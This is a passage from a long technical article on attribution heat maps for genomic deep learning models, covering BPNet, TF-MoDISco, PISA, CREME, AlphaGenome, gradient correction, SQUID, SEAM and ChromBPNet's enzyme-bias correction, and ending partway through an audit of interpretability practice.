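| Height of original letter | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The last row is the average loss from changing a letter. If $x_{i \to b}$ is the sequence with letter $b$ at position $i$, the height is

$$h_i = f(x) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b \neq x_i} f(x_{i \to b})$$

A sequence logo draws each letter at this height. In the example, a tall TCA is above the line, the first G vanishes, and the last G is slightly below the line because every replacement would improve binding. The logo is easier to read than the table but less detailed. For example, it doesn't show that changing the A to G weakens binding only half as much as changing it to C or T.

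Like occlusion, in silico mutagenesis underrates redundant parts, such as two motifs when either alone is enough. It also takes about 3,000 predictions for a sequence of 1,000 letters, so explaining many thousands of sequences takes a lot of computation.

### BPNet and the choice of one number

*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) describes BPNet, a network trained on ChIP-nexus measurements of the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 in mouse embryonic stem cells. The data covered 147,974 regions of 1,000 letters each. For each region, BPNet predicts a binding profile, consisting of the total number of fragments and how they are spread over the positions on each DNA strand.

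The researchers tested the network on three chromosomes left out of training. It predicted the positions of the peaks about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. Its predicted totals were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments. The researchers suggest that the totals depend partly on things that can't be determined from a stretch of 1,000 letters, such as how the cell has packed the surrounding DNA.

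An attribution method explains a single number, but a profile for one protein has 2,000, one for each position on each strand. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues combined them into a weighted sum:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{j} p_j\, f_j(x)$$

Here $f_j$ is the network's raw score for output position $j$, and $p_j$ is the predicted share of fragments there. The calculation treats $p_j$ as a constant. A letter therefore gets high relevance if it raised the score at positions where the network predicts strong binding. Using the sum also avoids making 2,000 maps for each sequence and adding them up.

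They computed each letter's relevance with DeepLIFT, which passes the difference between the network's output and its output on a baseline input backwards through the network, much as LRP passes the output. They chose a baseline of all zeros, which isn't a DNA sequence, because the resulting scores agreed best with in silico mutagenesis.

The motifs a researcher finds can depend on which number the map explains. *ChromBPNet* applies a similar network to chromatin accessibility, which measures how open the DNA is to proteins at each position. Maps of the total signal revealed 26 to 47 motifs, depending on the cell type and experiment, while maps of the profile's shape revealed 49 to 114.

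### Turning many maps into motifs

A map of one region may show a tall TCA, but it takes many maps to establish that TCA is part of a pattern the network uses throughout the genome. TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, collects these patterns automatically. For BPNet, it worked as follows:

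1. Add up the relevance in every window of 21 letters.
2. Do the same for shuffled sequences, and keep only real windows whose totals are too large to be likely by chance. This gave 145,748 stretches, called seqlets.
3. Extend the seqlets to 70 letters, align them in pairs and measure their similarity.
4. Group similar seqlets and average the scores in each group to obtain a motif.

TF-MoDISco compares sets of scores using a continuous version of the Jaccard similarity, which divides their overlap by their combined extent. Shrikumar and colleagues compare the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), which matches them at one position, and (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), which matches them at six. Ordinary correlation rates the first of these two as more similar, at 0.98 against 0.87, because the single large score dominates. Applied directly to these numbers, the continuous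 Jaccard similarity rates the second as more similar, at 7/11 against 4/11.

TF-MoDISco also works better with scores for letters that are absent from the sequence at a given position. Gradient times input scores every absent letter as zero because its input is zero, but the gradient alone estimates what that letter would contribute if it were there. These hypothetical scores show what pattern the network responds to where the actual sequence matches it imperfectly. Shrikumar and colleagues compare them to an autocomplete function.

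TF-MoDISco found 51 motifs in the BPNet maps. Eighteen were more than 40 letters long, and most of these came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. Because the copies are nearly identical, an ordinary logo, which shows how common each letter is at each position, made their whole length look important. The logo of average relevance picked out the short parts that affected binding. The other 33 motifs included close variants, and the researchers chose 11 to represent them. Two of the 11 belonged to Zic3 and Esrrb, proteins that were not in the training data. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues then measured the binding of both proteins and found signal at the predicted sites, though it was more diffuse for Esrrb.

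This procedure is now a standard source of motifs. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest version of a widely used motif database, includes motifs obtained with BPNet, DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco for 240 human transcription factors. But a motif on a map doesn't identify the protein that binds there, because related proteins have similar motifs. *Synergistic and antagonistic activities of IRF8 and FOS enhancer pairs* therefore treats the proteins it infers from such maps as unconfirmed until someone tests them in the laboratory.

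A missing motif also does not prove that a protein is absent. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* recovered the Nanog motif from a model of binding, but not from a model of accessibility in the same cells. Nanog binds mainly where other proteins have already opened the DNA, so its motif adds little to a prediction of accessibility.

### Motif spacing and the test in living cells

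Avsec, Weilert and colleagues next used BPNet to find out how the distance between motifs affects binding. They inserted motif A into the middle of 128 random sequences and measured the height $h_A$ of the predicted peak. They then added motif B at a distance of up to 160 letters and measured the peak again, giving $h_{AB}$. The effect of B on A was

$$\frac{h_{AB} - (h_B - h_0)}{h_A}$$

where $h_B$ is the height at the same place with only motif B in the sequence, and $h_0$ is the height with neither. Subtracting $h_B - h_0$ removes the signal that B would produce there by itself. A ratio of 2 means that B doubles the binding at A.

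A Sox2 motif strengthened the binding of Nanog, especially within 35 letters, but a Nanog motif did not strengthen the binding of Sox2. The combined Oct4-Sox2 motif strengthened the binding of the other proteins from as far away as 150 letters. That is roughly the length of DNA wound around one nucleosome, the protein spool on which cells pack DNA, and Oct4 and Sox2 can open packed DNA for other proteins. Removing motifs from real sequences gave similar patterns with smaller effects.

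The most surprising result was that Nanog bound more strongly when a second Nanog motif lay at certain distances, which recurred about every 10.5 letters. DNA makes one full turn in about that length, so motifs at these distances face the same way. The researchers had not given the network any information about the shape of DNA. The relevance maps showed the same repeating pattern in the A and T letters on either side of the Nanog motif, while a logo of letter frequencies did not. The researchers also found the pattern in the ChIP-nexus measurements. BPNet was trained on those measurements, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it means that the pattern was not an artifact of the attribution method.

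Counting how often two motifs occur at each distance would have been misleading, because 83 percent of the most common distances came from old viral DNA. Motifs in this DNA have a fixed spacing because they were copied together, so the spacing is not evidence that it helps proteins bind.

To test the predictions, the researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on mouse stem cells. In a region with one Sox2 motif, one Nanog motif and rhythmic Nanog binding, they changed two DNA letters in one motif or the other. Changing the Sox2 motif removed the Sox2 peak, almost eliminated Nanog binding nearby and weakened it at the Nanog motif. Changing the Nanog motif removed the Nanog peak and reduced Nanog binding around it, but did not affect Sox2 binding. BPNet had predicted all of these results.

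This is stronger evidence than a deletion test because the result came from cells, not the model being explained. But it covers only one region, which the researchers chose because it showed the patterns they wanted to test. They also damaged whole motifs, so the result doesn't show that the heights of individual letters were right.

### A map for every output position

The weighted sum used for BPNet doesn't show where in the profile a letter has its effect. If a motif lowers the signal by 3 in the middle of a region and raises it by 1.5 on each side, its effects add up to zero. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) introduced PISA, which makes a separate map for each output position. The result is a grid of scores $P_{i \to j}$, the contribution of input letter $i$ to the prediction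 at position $j$.

McAnany and colleagues found a real case of such cancellation in fruit fly embryos. A repeated CA pattern made the DNA less accessible over about 50 letters and slightly more accessible on either side. Where they noticed this effect, the ordinary map of the total signal was blank. When, on a computer, they replaced 712 copies of the pattern, the predicted dips flattened while the totals barely changed, as expected from the grid.

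PISA also shows how far an effect reaches. In a region near the mouse gene *Lefty1*, the Oct4-Sox2 motif influenced the Oct4 profile over about 150 letters, but the Nanog motifs influenced Nanog binding only close by. In a fruit fly region, one motif for the protein Zelda affected accessibility over about 800 letters. The grid can also reveal signals caused by the enzymes used in the experiment. The drawback is that the picture contains many more numbers. The researchers also have a simpler plot that connects inputs to outputs with coloured lines, but they found it hard to interpret for one region where the effects of three Zelda motifs overlap, so they used the full grid there.

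They also tested the underlying predictions in yeast. They used their network to design small changes to the DNA near the gene *PHO5* that should move a nucleosome away from a binding site. Two of the three designs they built worked as predicted. In the third, the network wrongly predicted that a stable nucleosome would remain in place.

### Motifs that work only together

PISA removes the need to combine the outputs into one number, but each of its maps still divides an output among single letters. It therefore can't distinguish the two models in this invented example, which gives the predicted binding with and without motifs A and B:

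| Motifs present | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 3 | 1 |
| B only | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

In Model 1, each motif adds 2 to the prediction, whether or not the other is present. In Model 2, the two motifs add 4 together but nothing alone. Shapley values calculated against a baseline with neither motif give each motif 2 in both models, so the heat maps of a sequence with both motifs are identical. The models can be distinguished by calculating the interaction between the motifs, which is the prediction for both, minus the predictions for each alone, plus the prediction for neither. The interaction is 0 in Model 1 and 4 in Model 2.

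Researchers therefore supplement heat maps with experiments on the model. In the review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain that removing a motif tests whether it is necessary, inserting it into random sequences tests whether it is sufficient, and moving it tests the effect of position. Averaging over many random sequences keeps an accidental motif in one of them from distorting the result. In *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) combine heat maps with this kind of experiment. They change one motif and measure how much the relevance of the others changes, which takes far fewer predictions than testing every pair.

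### CREME and the Enformer model

Stretches of DNA called enhancers can also increase a gene's activity from thousands of letters away. Enformer, a transformer, predicts gene activity from about 400,000 letters, and a letter-by-letter map of an input that long is hard to read. *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics* (Toneyan and Koo, 2023) presents CREME, a set of tests that divides the input into tiles of 5,000 letters and shuffles, inserts or moves whole tiles.

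The researchers began with 4,527 sequences, each centred on the start of a gene active in K562 cells, a human leukaemia line. They shuffled the DNA outside the central tile ten times and averaged Enformer's predictions. Predicted activity fell for most genes and rose for some, so Enformer was using DNA outside the tile. The researchers then selected 152 sequences with strongly enhancing surroundings, 11 with silencing surroundings and 40 with neutral ones.

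Toneyan and Koo then shuffled one tile at a time to find which tiles were necessary. To test whether a tile was sufficient, they placed it and the gene's central tile in an otherwise shuffled sequence. The two tests often gave different results because most enhancers had little effect without the others.

They next looked for the set of tiles that mattered most. In each round they shuffled one more tile, choosing the one that reduced the gene's activity most. In the enhancing sequences, five tiles accounted for more than 80 percent of the activity on average. The combined effect was also close to the sum of the separate effects on average, but individual sequences differed widely. Of the 152 sequences, 65 were roughly additive, 59 had redundant enhancers, and 28 had enhancers that depended on each other. A map made by shuffling single tiles would underrate the enhancers in the 59 redundant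 sequences and count shared effects more than once in the 28 with interdependent enhancers.

These results describe Enformer and may not hold in cells. CREME found that most enhancers that affect Enformer's predictions are close to the gene. Cells may work this way, but the pattern may also come from a known weakness of the model. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* reports that distant enhancers have little effect on the predictions of such models. Toneyan and Koo advise treating findings like CREME's as hypotheses to test in the laboratory. They also warn that shuffled sequences may be unlike anything in the network's training data, an objection that also applies to deleting words from a review.

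### AlphaGenome and disease variants

BPNet's first author, Žiga Avsec, later worked on a much larger model at Google DeepMind. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes this network, which takes a million letters of DNA and makes 5,930 kinds of prediction for human cells, including gene activity, accessibility and protein binding. To make a heat map, the researchers choose one prediction, such as the activity of one gene in one type of cell, and apply in silico mutagenesis. Mapping the whole input would take three million predictions. At just under a second each, they would take about a month on one chip, so the researchers map only a short window around the place of interest.

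For a mutation linked to disease, they make one map of the usual sequence and another of the altered one. Their main example, found in a form of leukaemia, replaces a C with ACG about 7,500 letters from the cancer gene *TAL1*. In the usual sequence, no single-letter change within 40 letters of this place affected *TAL1*'s predicted activity. On the map of the altered sequence, a motif for the protein MYB stood out. Laboratory researchers had already found in 2014 that the mutation creates a MYB site and switches the gene on. The second map also highlighted a nearby motif resembling those of the ETS family of proteins, but nobody has yet established that motif's role.

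The first map could not have shown that this mutation is dangerous, because in silico mutagenesis tests only single-letter replacements and this mutation also adds letters. A blank stretch on a map therefore doesn't mean that every mutation there is harmless.

The closest experimental check is the laboratory version of in silico mutagenesis, in which researchers change the letters of a short piece of real DNA one at a time and measure how strongly each version activates a test gene. AlphaGenome's predictions of accessibility in the matching cell type correlated with these measurements at 0.57. A fitted combination of its predictions across cell types and kinds of measurement raised the correlation to 0.65. The maps thus contain real information about single letters, but the heights of individual letters can be quite inaccurate.

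Predictions can also be checked against natural genetic differences between people. For 17,675 single-letter variants known to affect gene activity, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50. When Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues compared only the sizes of the effects, ignoring direction, the correlation fell to 0.10, so most of the agreement came from predicting whether a variant raises or lowers activity. For accessibility, the ordinary correlation was 0.74 with direction included and 0.45 for size alone. These comparisons mix many genes and tissues, so they don't measure the accuracy of heights within one map. But they are a reason to trust the sign of a predicted effect on gene activity more than its size.

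The researchers also compared AlphaGenome's predictions with experiments that switch off enhancers in cells to see which genes respond. Without training on this task, AlphaGenome performed within 1 percent of a model built for it, but it underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers.

Other researchers now use AlphaGenome to study variants whose effects are unknown. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* applies it to five variants that statistical evidence had linked to this inflammatory disease of the spine. Users still have to choose which prediction is relevant. For variants of the blood group gene *RHD*, *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* uses predictions for K562 cells because the gene is active in them.

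A predicted change in a cell may also have no effect on a person's health. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues found that variants thought to cause diseases or other traits were much more likely than matched controls to have very large predicted effects. But selecting only variants with such large predicted effects missed many of the likely causes, especially for traits that depend on many genes.

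## False signals in DNA heat maps and their corrections

Letters can stand out on a DNA heat map even though they play no part in gene regulation. One cause is that a gradient also measures changes that no DNA sequence can undergo. Another is that a network can make accurate predictions and still respond erratically to small changes. The laboratory method can also leave its own pattern in the data, and an accurate network will learn that pattern along with the biology.

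### Slopes in impossible directions

In one-hot encoding, the four numbers at each position always add up to 1, but a gradient is calculated as if each could change independently. For example, it measures how the network's output would change if the entry for A rose from 1 to 1.01 while the others stayed at 0. No such input occurs in training or in tests on held-out DNA, so the network can respond to it in any way without losing accuracy.

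Adding one term to a network $f$ shows how much freedom this leaves:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

The bracketed term is zero for every real sequence, so $\tilde f$ and $f$ make identical predictions. But all four gradients of $\tilde f$ are larger by $c$, and no amount of DNA data can determine $c$.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this arbitrary part. The four numbers keep their sum of 1 only if their changes add up to zero. The direction at right angles to all such changes is $n = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$. Subtracting the part of the gradient $G$ that lies along $n$ gives

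$$G^{\text{corrected}} = G - (G \cdot n)\,n = G - \mu\,(1,1,1,1), \qquad \mu = \tfrac14\,(G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)$$

The correction subtracts the mean of the four gradients at each position. If the gradients for A, C, G and T are (1.4, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8), the mean is 1.1 and the corrected values are (0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3). Suppose the sequence has a T here. Before the correction, gradient times input gives the T a relevance of 0.8, so it seems to help. After the correction, its relevance is −0.3, which makes more sense because T is the worst of the four letters at this position. The correction doesn't change the estimated gain from replacing T with A, which is 0.6.

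When the network is linear, the corrected gradient also agrees with in silico mutagenesis, up to a factor that is the same for every letter. An A in this example would have a height of 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4 in a mutagenesis logo, which is 4/3 of the corrected gradient. In silico mutagenesis needs no correction because it only compares real sequences.

The gradient in the example points almost 80 degrees away from the set of allowed inputs. In the networks that Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo trained on artificial DNA, the angle exceeded 60 degrees at about 5 to 15 percent of positions and 30 degrees at 20 to 40 percent. The angles were similar in networks trained on real protein-binding data. They tended to be larger when training started from larger random weights.

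The artificial data consisted of 20,000 sequences of 200 letters with planted motifs. The researchers trained four network designs, 50 times each, to recognise sequences with three to five motifs from a particular group. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs on three measures of similarity. It helped plain gradients, integrated gradients and two other gradient methods.

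The right map is unknown for real binding data, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map of 50 networks instead. The correction moved positions with larger angles closer to that average. This is weaker evidence, since averaging removes random noise but keeps any error that the networks share. They also show cleaner logos from several published models, but they selected many of these examples because the motifs looked convincing after the correction.

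The correction takes one line of code, and the researchers rarely saw it make a map look worse, so they recommend always using it. It often changes little because many of the large angles occur where the scores are low. It has the largest effect where all four scores have the same sign. After correction, integrated gradients generally no longer add up to the change in output from an all-zero baseline. This is a small loss because the network's output for a sequence of zeros has no biological meaning.

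### Choosing a model by its maps

Gradients can be misleading even in directions that DNA can take. Adding a ripple such as $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ to a smooth function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. A network can become similarly rough if it keeps fitting quirks of its training data after its accuracy on new data stops improving. Researchers call this benign overfitting because it doesn't make the predictions worse, though it can still distort the maps.

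In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) measured how much map quality varies among accurate models. They trained 390 networks on the same kind of artificial data and kept the 327 that classified new sequences almost perfectly. For each network, they divided the average relevance of the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This ratio varied widely, and a network's accuracy did not predict it.

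Researchers can't calculate the ratio for real DNA because they don't know which letters should be relevant. Majdandzic and colleagues therefore propose two measures of consistency, which assume that real motifs recur across many maps while noise differs between maps.

The simpler measure takes the highest-scored tenth of each map and counts the six-letter words there. It then compares their frequencies with those in all the sequences:

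$$D = \sum_w p_w \log \frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

Here $p_w$ is the frequency of word $w$ in the highlighted stretches and $q_w$ is its frequency overall. If a word makes up 4 percent of the highlighted stretches but only 0.1 percent of the DNA, it adds $0.04 \times \ln 40$, or about 0.15, to the total. If the highlights are scattered noise, the total is near zero, because words are about as frequent in the highlighted stretches as they are overall.

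The second measure uses the scores themselves. After the gradient correction, the four scores at a position add up to zero, so three numbers describe them fully. The measure averages the scores over three neighbouring positions and treats each average as an arrow in three-dimensional space. If a network responds to the same motifs throughout the data, the arrows cluster in a few directions. The measure compares this pattern of arrows with a blurred copy of the pattern.

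On the artificial data, both measures tended to be higher for networks with better maps, though the correlation was far from perfect. The researchers then applied them to 26 existing models of chromatin accessibility. The most accurate models did not have the most consistent maps, and some slightly less accurate models had maps with clearer motifs. The researchers checked these maps only by looking at the logos, so the result rests partly on plausibility.

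High consistency can also be misleading. Majdandzic and colleagues note that a model that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned many. A motif may also look inconsistent because its biological effect depends on its surroundings. The measures therefore work best for choosing among models of similar accuracy.

### Fitting a simpler model to mutated copies

Another way to deal with roughness is to look at a wider neighbourhood of the sequence. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, do this with a method called SQUID. It makes 100,000 copies of a sequence, typically with a random 10 percent of the letters changed, and records the network's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simpler model to these predictions:

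$$\phi(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \sum_b \theta_{i,b}\,x_{i,b}, \qquad \hat y = g(\phi)$$

The number $\theta_{i,b}$ is the effect of letter $b$ at position $i$, and these effects make up the heat map. The curve $g$ turns their sum into a prediction. SQUID resembles LIME, but LIME's weighted sum has no such curve. SQUID also estimates how widely the network's predictions scatter around the curve, since the scatter can vary along it.

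The curve is needed because the effects of mutations level off. Suppose a binding site adds 3 to a prediction, and either of two mutations lowers the prediction by 2. Both together can lower it by only 3, because that removes the site's whole contribution. A weighted sum can't fit both the single and double mutations exactly, but a curve that flattens at the bottom can. With 10 percent of letters changed, about 15 percent of the copies have at least two mutations in a seven-letter site. For one sequence with a site for the protein AP-1, a weighted sum accounted for 58 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, and SQUID for 86 percent.

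In one test, Seitz and colleagues trained a network to recognise binding sites of the protein GABPA. They saved one version early in training and another after 200 more passes through the data, by which point it had overfitted. SQUID's maps of 100 sequences changed much less between the two versions than maps made with gradients or DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT. In another test, they compared maps of 50 places in the genome that contain the same binding site. SQUID's maps were more alike than those of other methods for nearly all of the nine combinations of protein and network tested. But low variation is not always desirable, because a protein can bind the same site differently in different surroundings.

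Comparing the scores with laboratory measurements gives stronger evidence. Other researchers had measured how changing single letters at 15 disease-linked places in the genome affects gene activity. The table shows the average correlation between the scores and these measurements for three networks.

| Network | Gradient | In silico mutagenesis | SQUID without the curve | SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
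| Enformer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

SQUID was best for all three networks, but it beat in silico mutagenesis by only 0.03 to 0.05, and most of that gain came from the curve.

In silico mutagenesis gives exactly what the network predicts for each mutation, so SQUID agreed with the experiments better than the network's own predictions did. This is useful to biologists but a problem for anyone who wants to understand the network. If the network's prediction for a sequence depends on one of the irregularities that SQUID smooths away, SQUID's map will leave it out and represent the network less faithfully.

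SQUID can also include a term for every pair of letters, which shows interactions that an ordinary map can't. In 50 sequences with two AP-1 sites, damaging both sites lowered the prediction by more than the two separate losses combined, so each site could partly make up for the loss of the other. At one place with three AP-1 sites, the version without the curve found similar positive interactions between every pair of sites, which were false signals caused by the levelling off. With the curve, some interactions were positive and others negative.

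SQUID's main drawback is that it usually takes much more computation than in silico mutagenesis. The version with pairs became difficult to fit for sequences longer than about 100 letters. Seitz and colleagues therefore recommend SQUID for close study of a few sequences.

### How a mutation can change the map

SQUID summarises all the mutated copies in one map, which hides the new binding sites that some mutations create. *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAM, which makes a separate heat map for every copy and groups similar maps into clusters. Averaging the maps within a cluster reduces noise without mixing different mechanisms.

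To find out which mutations define a cluster, SEAM measures how varied the letters are at each position among the copies in it:

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log_2 p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of copies with letter $b$. When 10 percent of letters change at random, $H$ is normally 0.63 bits, because 90 percent of the copies keep the original letter and the rest are evenly split among the other three. A value near zero means that nearly all copies in the cluster have the same letter, so the mechanism probably requires it. A value well above 0.63 means that the copies share a damaged site, since different mutations can damage the same site. A cluster in which every copy has the same mutation would also score zero, so SEAM also records how often each position differs from the original.

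The researchers applied SEAM to DeepSTARR, a network that predicts the activity of fruit fly enhancers from 249 letters of DNA. In one cluster, every copy had the same mutation. *Decoding the Mechanistic Impact of Genetic Variation on Regulatory Sequences* (Seitz, 2025) identifies it as a change from A to C at position 121. This change turned an AP-1 site, which increases activity, into a site for the repressor TTK, and the predicted activity fell sharply. A map of the original sequence shows that this A is important, but not that replacing it with C creates a repressor site. In another cluster, two mutations moved the AP-1 site three letters to the right, and the predicted activity stayed about the same.

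Some effects appear only when two mutations occur together. In the promoter of the human gene *PIK3R3*, the stretch of DNA where its transcription starts, SEAM found a pair of mutations that created a motif called a CAAT box. Each mutation had little effect alone, but together they increased the predicted activity and reversed the direction in which the cell would read the DNA. The map also highlighted a start signal that was already in the original sequence but had appeared inactive. Changing one letter at a time would have missed these effects and the start signal.

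These are predictions about what mutations would do, and Seitz and colleagues did not make the mutations in cells. SEAM also depends on the attribution method used for the individual maps. If that method divides an interaction misleadingly between two letters, clustering the maps doesn't correct the error.

SEAM found that many maps also contain a faint, spread-out signal that hardly changes from cluster to cluster. Subtracting this signal made the motifs clearer. In the promoter of the gene *PPIF*, the signal followed the proportion of G and C letters. It was much the same in networks trained on two different laboratory measurements of accessibility, which makes it less likely to be an artifact of either one, but networks of the same design could still share a flaw. Seitz and colleagues suspect that the signal reflects physical properties of the DNA, such as shape or flexibility.

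### Separating the enzyme's preference from gene regulation

Smoothing and averaging can't remove a false signal that is present throughout the training data. ATAC-seq, a common way to measure accessibility, uses the enzyme Tn5 to insert short pieces of DNA into the genome. Tn5 mostly reaches open DNA, so many insertions in a region indicate that the region is open. But Tn5 also inserts more readily into some sequences than others. A network that predicts exact insertion positions has to learn this preference, and a faithful map will show it. Since the preference is the same everywhere, it could even raise a model's consistency score.

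*ChromBPNet* demonstrates the problem in K562 cells. Maps of the total number of insertions in a region highlighted motifs of known proteins, but maps of how the insertions were distributed within the region highlighted many letters that matched no known protein. The most prominent false motifs resembled Tn5's preferred sequences. DNase-seq, which uses a different enzyme to cut accessible DNA, had the same problem to a much lesser extent.

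ChromBPNet separates the two influences with two networks. The researchers first train a small network on closed regions of the genome, where few proteins bind and the pattern of insertions mainly reflects the enzyme. They then freeze this bias model and train a larger network alongside it on open regions. As Cakmakci and Li (2026), in *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models*, explain, the networks' scores for each position are added before a softmax turns them into shares:

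$$p_j = \frac{e^{a_j + b_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k + b_k}}$$

Here $a_j$ comes from the bias model and $b_j$ from the larger network. Suppose two positions are equally open, but Tn5 cuts the first four times as often. The bias model can supply scores of $\ln 4$ and 0, which give shares of 80 and 20 percent, so training does not push the larger network to learn the difference. After training, the researchers disconnect the bias model and make the heat map from the larger network alone, which predicts 50 percent for each position.

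At a binding site of the protein CTCF in GM12878, a line of human blood cells, the uncorrected map highlighted the CTCF motif and many unrelated letters around it. The corrected map highlighted the CTCF motif and two weak motifs for the repressor ZBTB7A, which the false signals had hidden. The corrected prediction also showed a clear dip in insertions where CTCF protects the DNA, although the measured data had obscured it. Across 30,000 regions, the correction removed all the Tn5 motifs from the list that TF-MoDISco compiled from the maps.

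McAnany and colleagues saw the same effect in their PISA grids for fruit fly embryos. Tn5's preference appeared as a diagonal band because a letter affects only nearby insertions. The band made the effects of three Zelda motifs hard to see. After the correction, those effects were the only visible signal.

A cleaner map could also mean that the correction had removed something real. One check used motifs for GATA proteins, which GM12878 cells don't produce. The uncorrected model still predicted a dip in insertions at these motifs, but the corrected model did not. Another check compared ATAC-seq with DNase-seq. They use enzymes with different preferences, so their profiles should be more similar once both preferences are removed. In K562 cells, the average distance between the two measured profiles was 0.81, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.58 between uncorrected predictions, which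 lack the random gaps of the measurements, and 0.26 between corrected ones. Correction also reduced the distance between the heat maps from 0.15 to 0.10.

How well the correction works depends on the bias model. If the bias model learns a transcription factor's motif, the larger network is less likely to learn it, and the motif may disappear from the corrected map. The ChromBPNet researchers therefore check the bias model's own maps for such motifs. They also found that training the bias model on purified DNA, which lacks the proteins that package DNA in cells, left false signals rich in G and C. Two existing correction methods, TOBIAS and HINT-ATAC, removed only part of the Tn5 signal.

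Cakmakci and Li found that ChromBPNet's corrected predictions fitted the measured ATAC-seq profiles worse than those of the other models they tested. Some loss of fit is expected, because the measurements include the enzyme's preference and the corrected predictions are meant to leave it out. The fit therefore can't show whether the correction worked.

A more direct test is to put Tn5's preferred sequences into random DNA and see whether the corrected model still responds to them. In *Epigenomic landscape of single vascular cells reflects developmental origin*, researchers retrained any model that, in this test, predicted more than 0.2 percent of a region's insertions at a single position. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* describes a much larger set of 1,015 ChromBPNet models for 203 cell types. All used the same bias model, trained on a single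 group of heart cells, so the researchers first confirmed that it had learned Tn5 motifs and no transcription factor motifs.

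## Two audits of genomic heat maps

Researchers who publish DNA heat maps usually choose which ones to show, as Majdandzic and colleagues did with some of their corrected logos. Such examples don't show how often the maps fail. Two groups have tried to find out by testing attribution methods on thousands of DNA sequences or genetic variants.

### How genomics papers check their explanations

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, began by surveying papers from 2010 to 2025. They searched a literature database for abstracts that mentioned interpretability, genomics and machine learning, and found 3,575 papers. These included papers on proteins, RNA and gene expression, so the results cover genomics in general, not only DNA heat maps. Zhou and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to read each paper and record which interpretability methods the researchers used and how they checked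 the results.

Researchers used only one method in 86 percent of the papers, relied on visual inspection in nearly half, and tested their explanations in the laboratory in 2.81 percent. In most papers, they showed one to three examples that matched known biology, typically without saying whether they had looked at others.

One of the three researchers checked 100 random papers by hand and agreed with the language model 98 percent of the time, which is good enough for a figure like 86 percent. This sample gives less support to the 2.81 percent figure, because it would include only about three papers with laboratory tests. The researcher and the language model agreed on the type of check 96 percent of the time, so the language model's mistakes may be as common as the laboratory tests it was counting.

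### Five proteins, three networks and five methods

Zhou and colleagues then ran their own experiment on five transcription factors. For each one, they collected DNA sequences that it binds and unbound sequences from the same chromosomes. They expected CTCF and MAX to be easy because their motifs give a strong signal. They chose GATA1 for its short, variable motif. SP1 binds in DNA rich in G and C, and TBP in DNA rich in A and T, so they used these two to test whether the maps would show the motif or just the general mix of letters.

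The researchers trained three networks, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, to tell bound from unbound sequences. All three had already been trained on general patterns in large amounts of DNA. The researchers made maps with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which changes each letter and measures how the network's predictions for the other letters shift.

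The methods often disagreed. The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME, and the lowest was −0.021, for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian. The researchers also compared the lists of 20 highest-scored positions from each pair of methods, dividing the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. The highest result was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

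These numbers reflect more agreement than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues interpret 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, but two lists of 20 positions with that score share about 13. Two random lists from a window of 512 letters would share fewer than one on average.

The rank correlations cover all 512 positions, most of which may hardly affect the network's output. If two maps agreed perfectly on the top 20 letters and ordered the other 492 at random, their rank correlation would be only about 0.11. Two maps can therefore agree well on the letters that matter even if their correlation is below 0.4.

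Some disagreement is also expected because the methods measure different things. The categorical Jacobian, for instance, doesn't explain the binding prediction. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also attributes some misinterpretations to how researchers display the scores.

### Did the maps find the binding sites?

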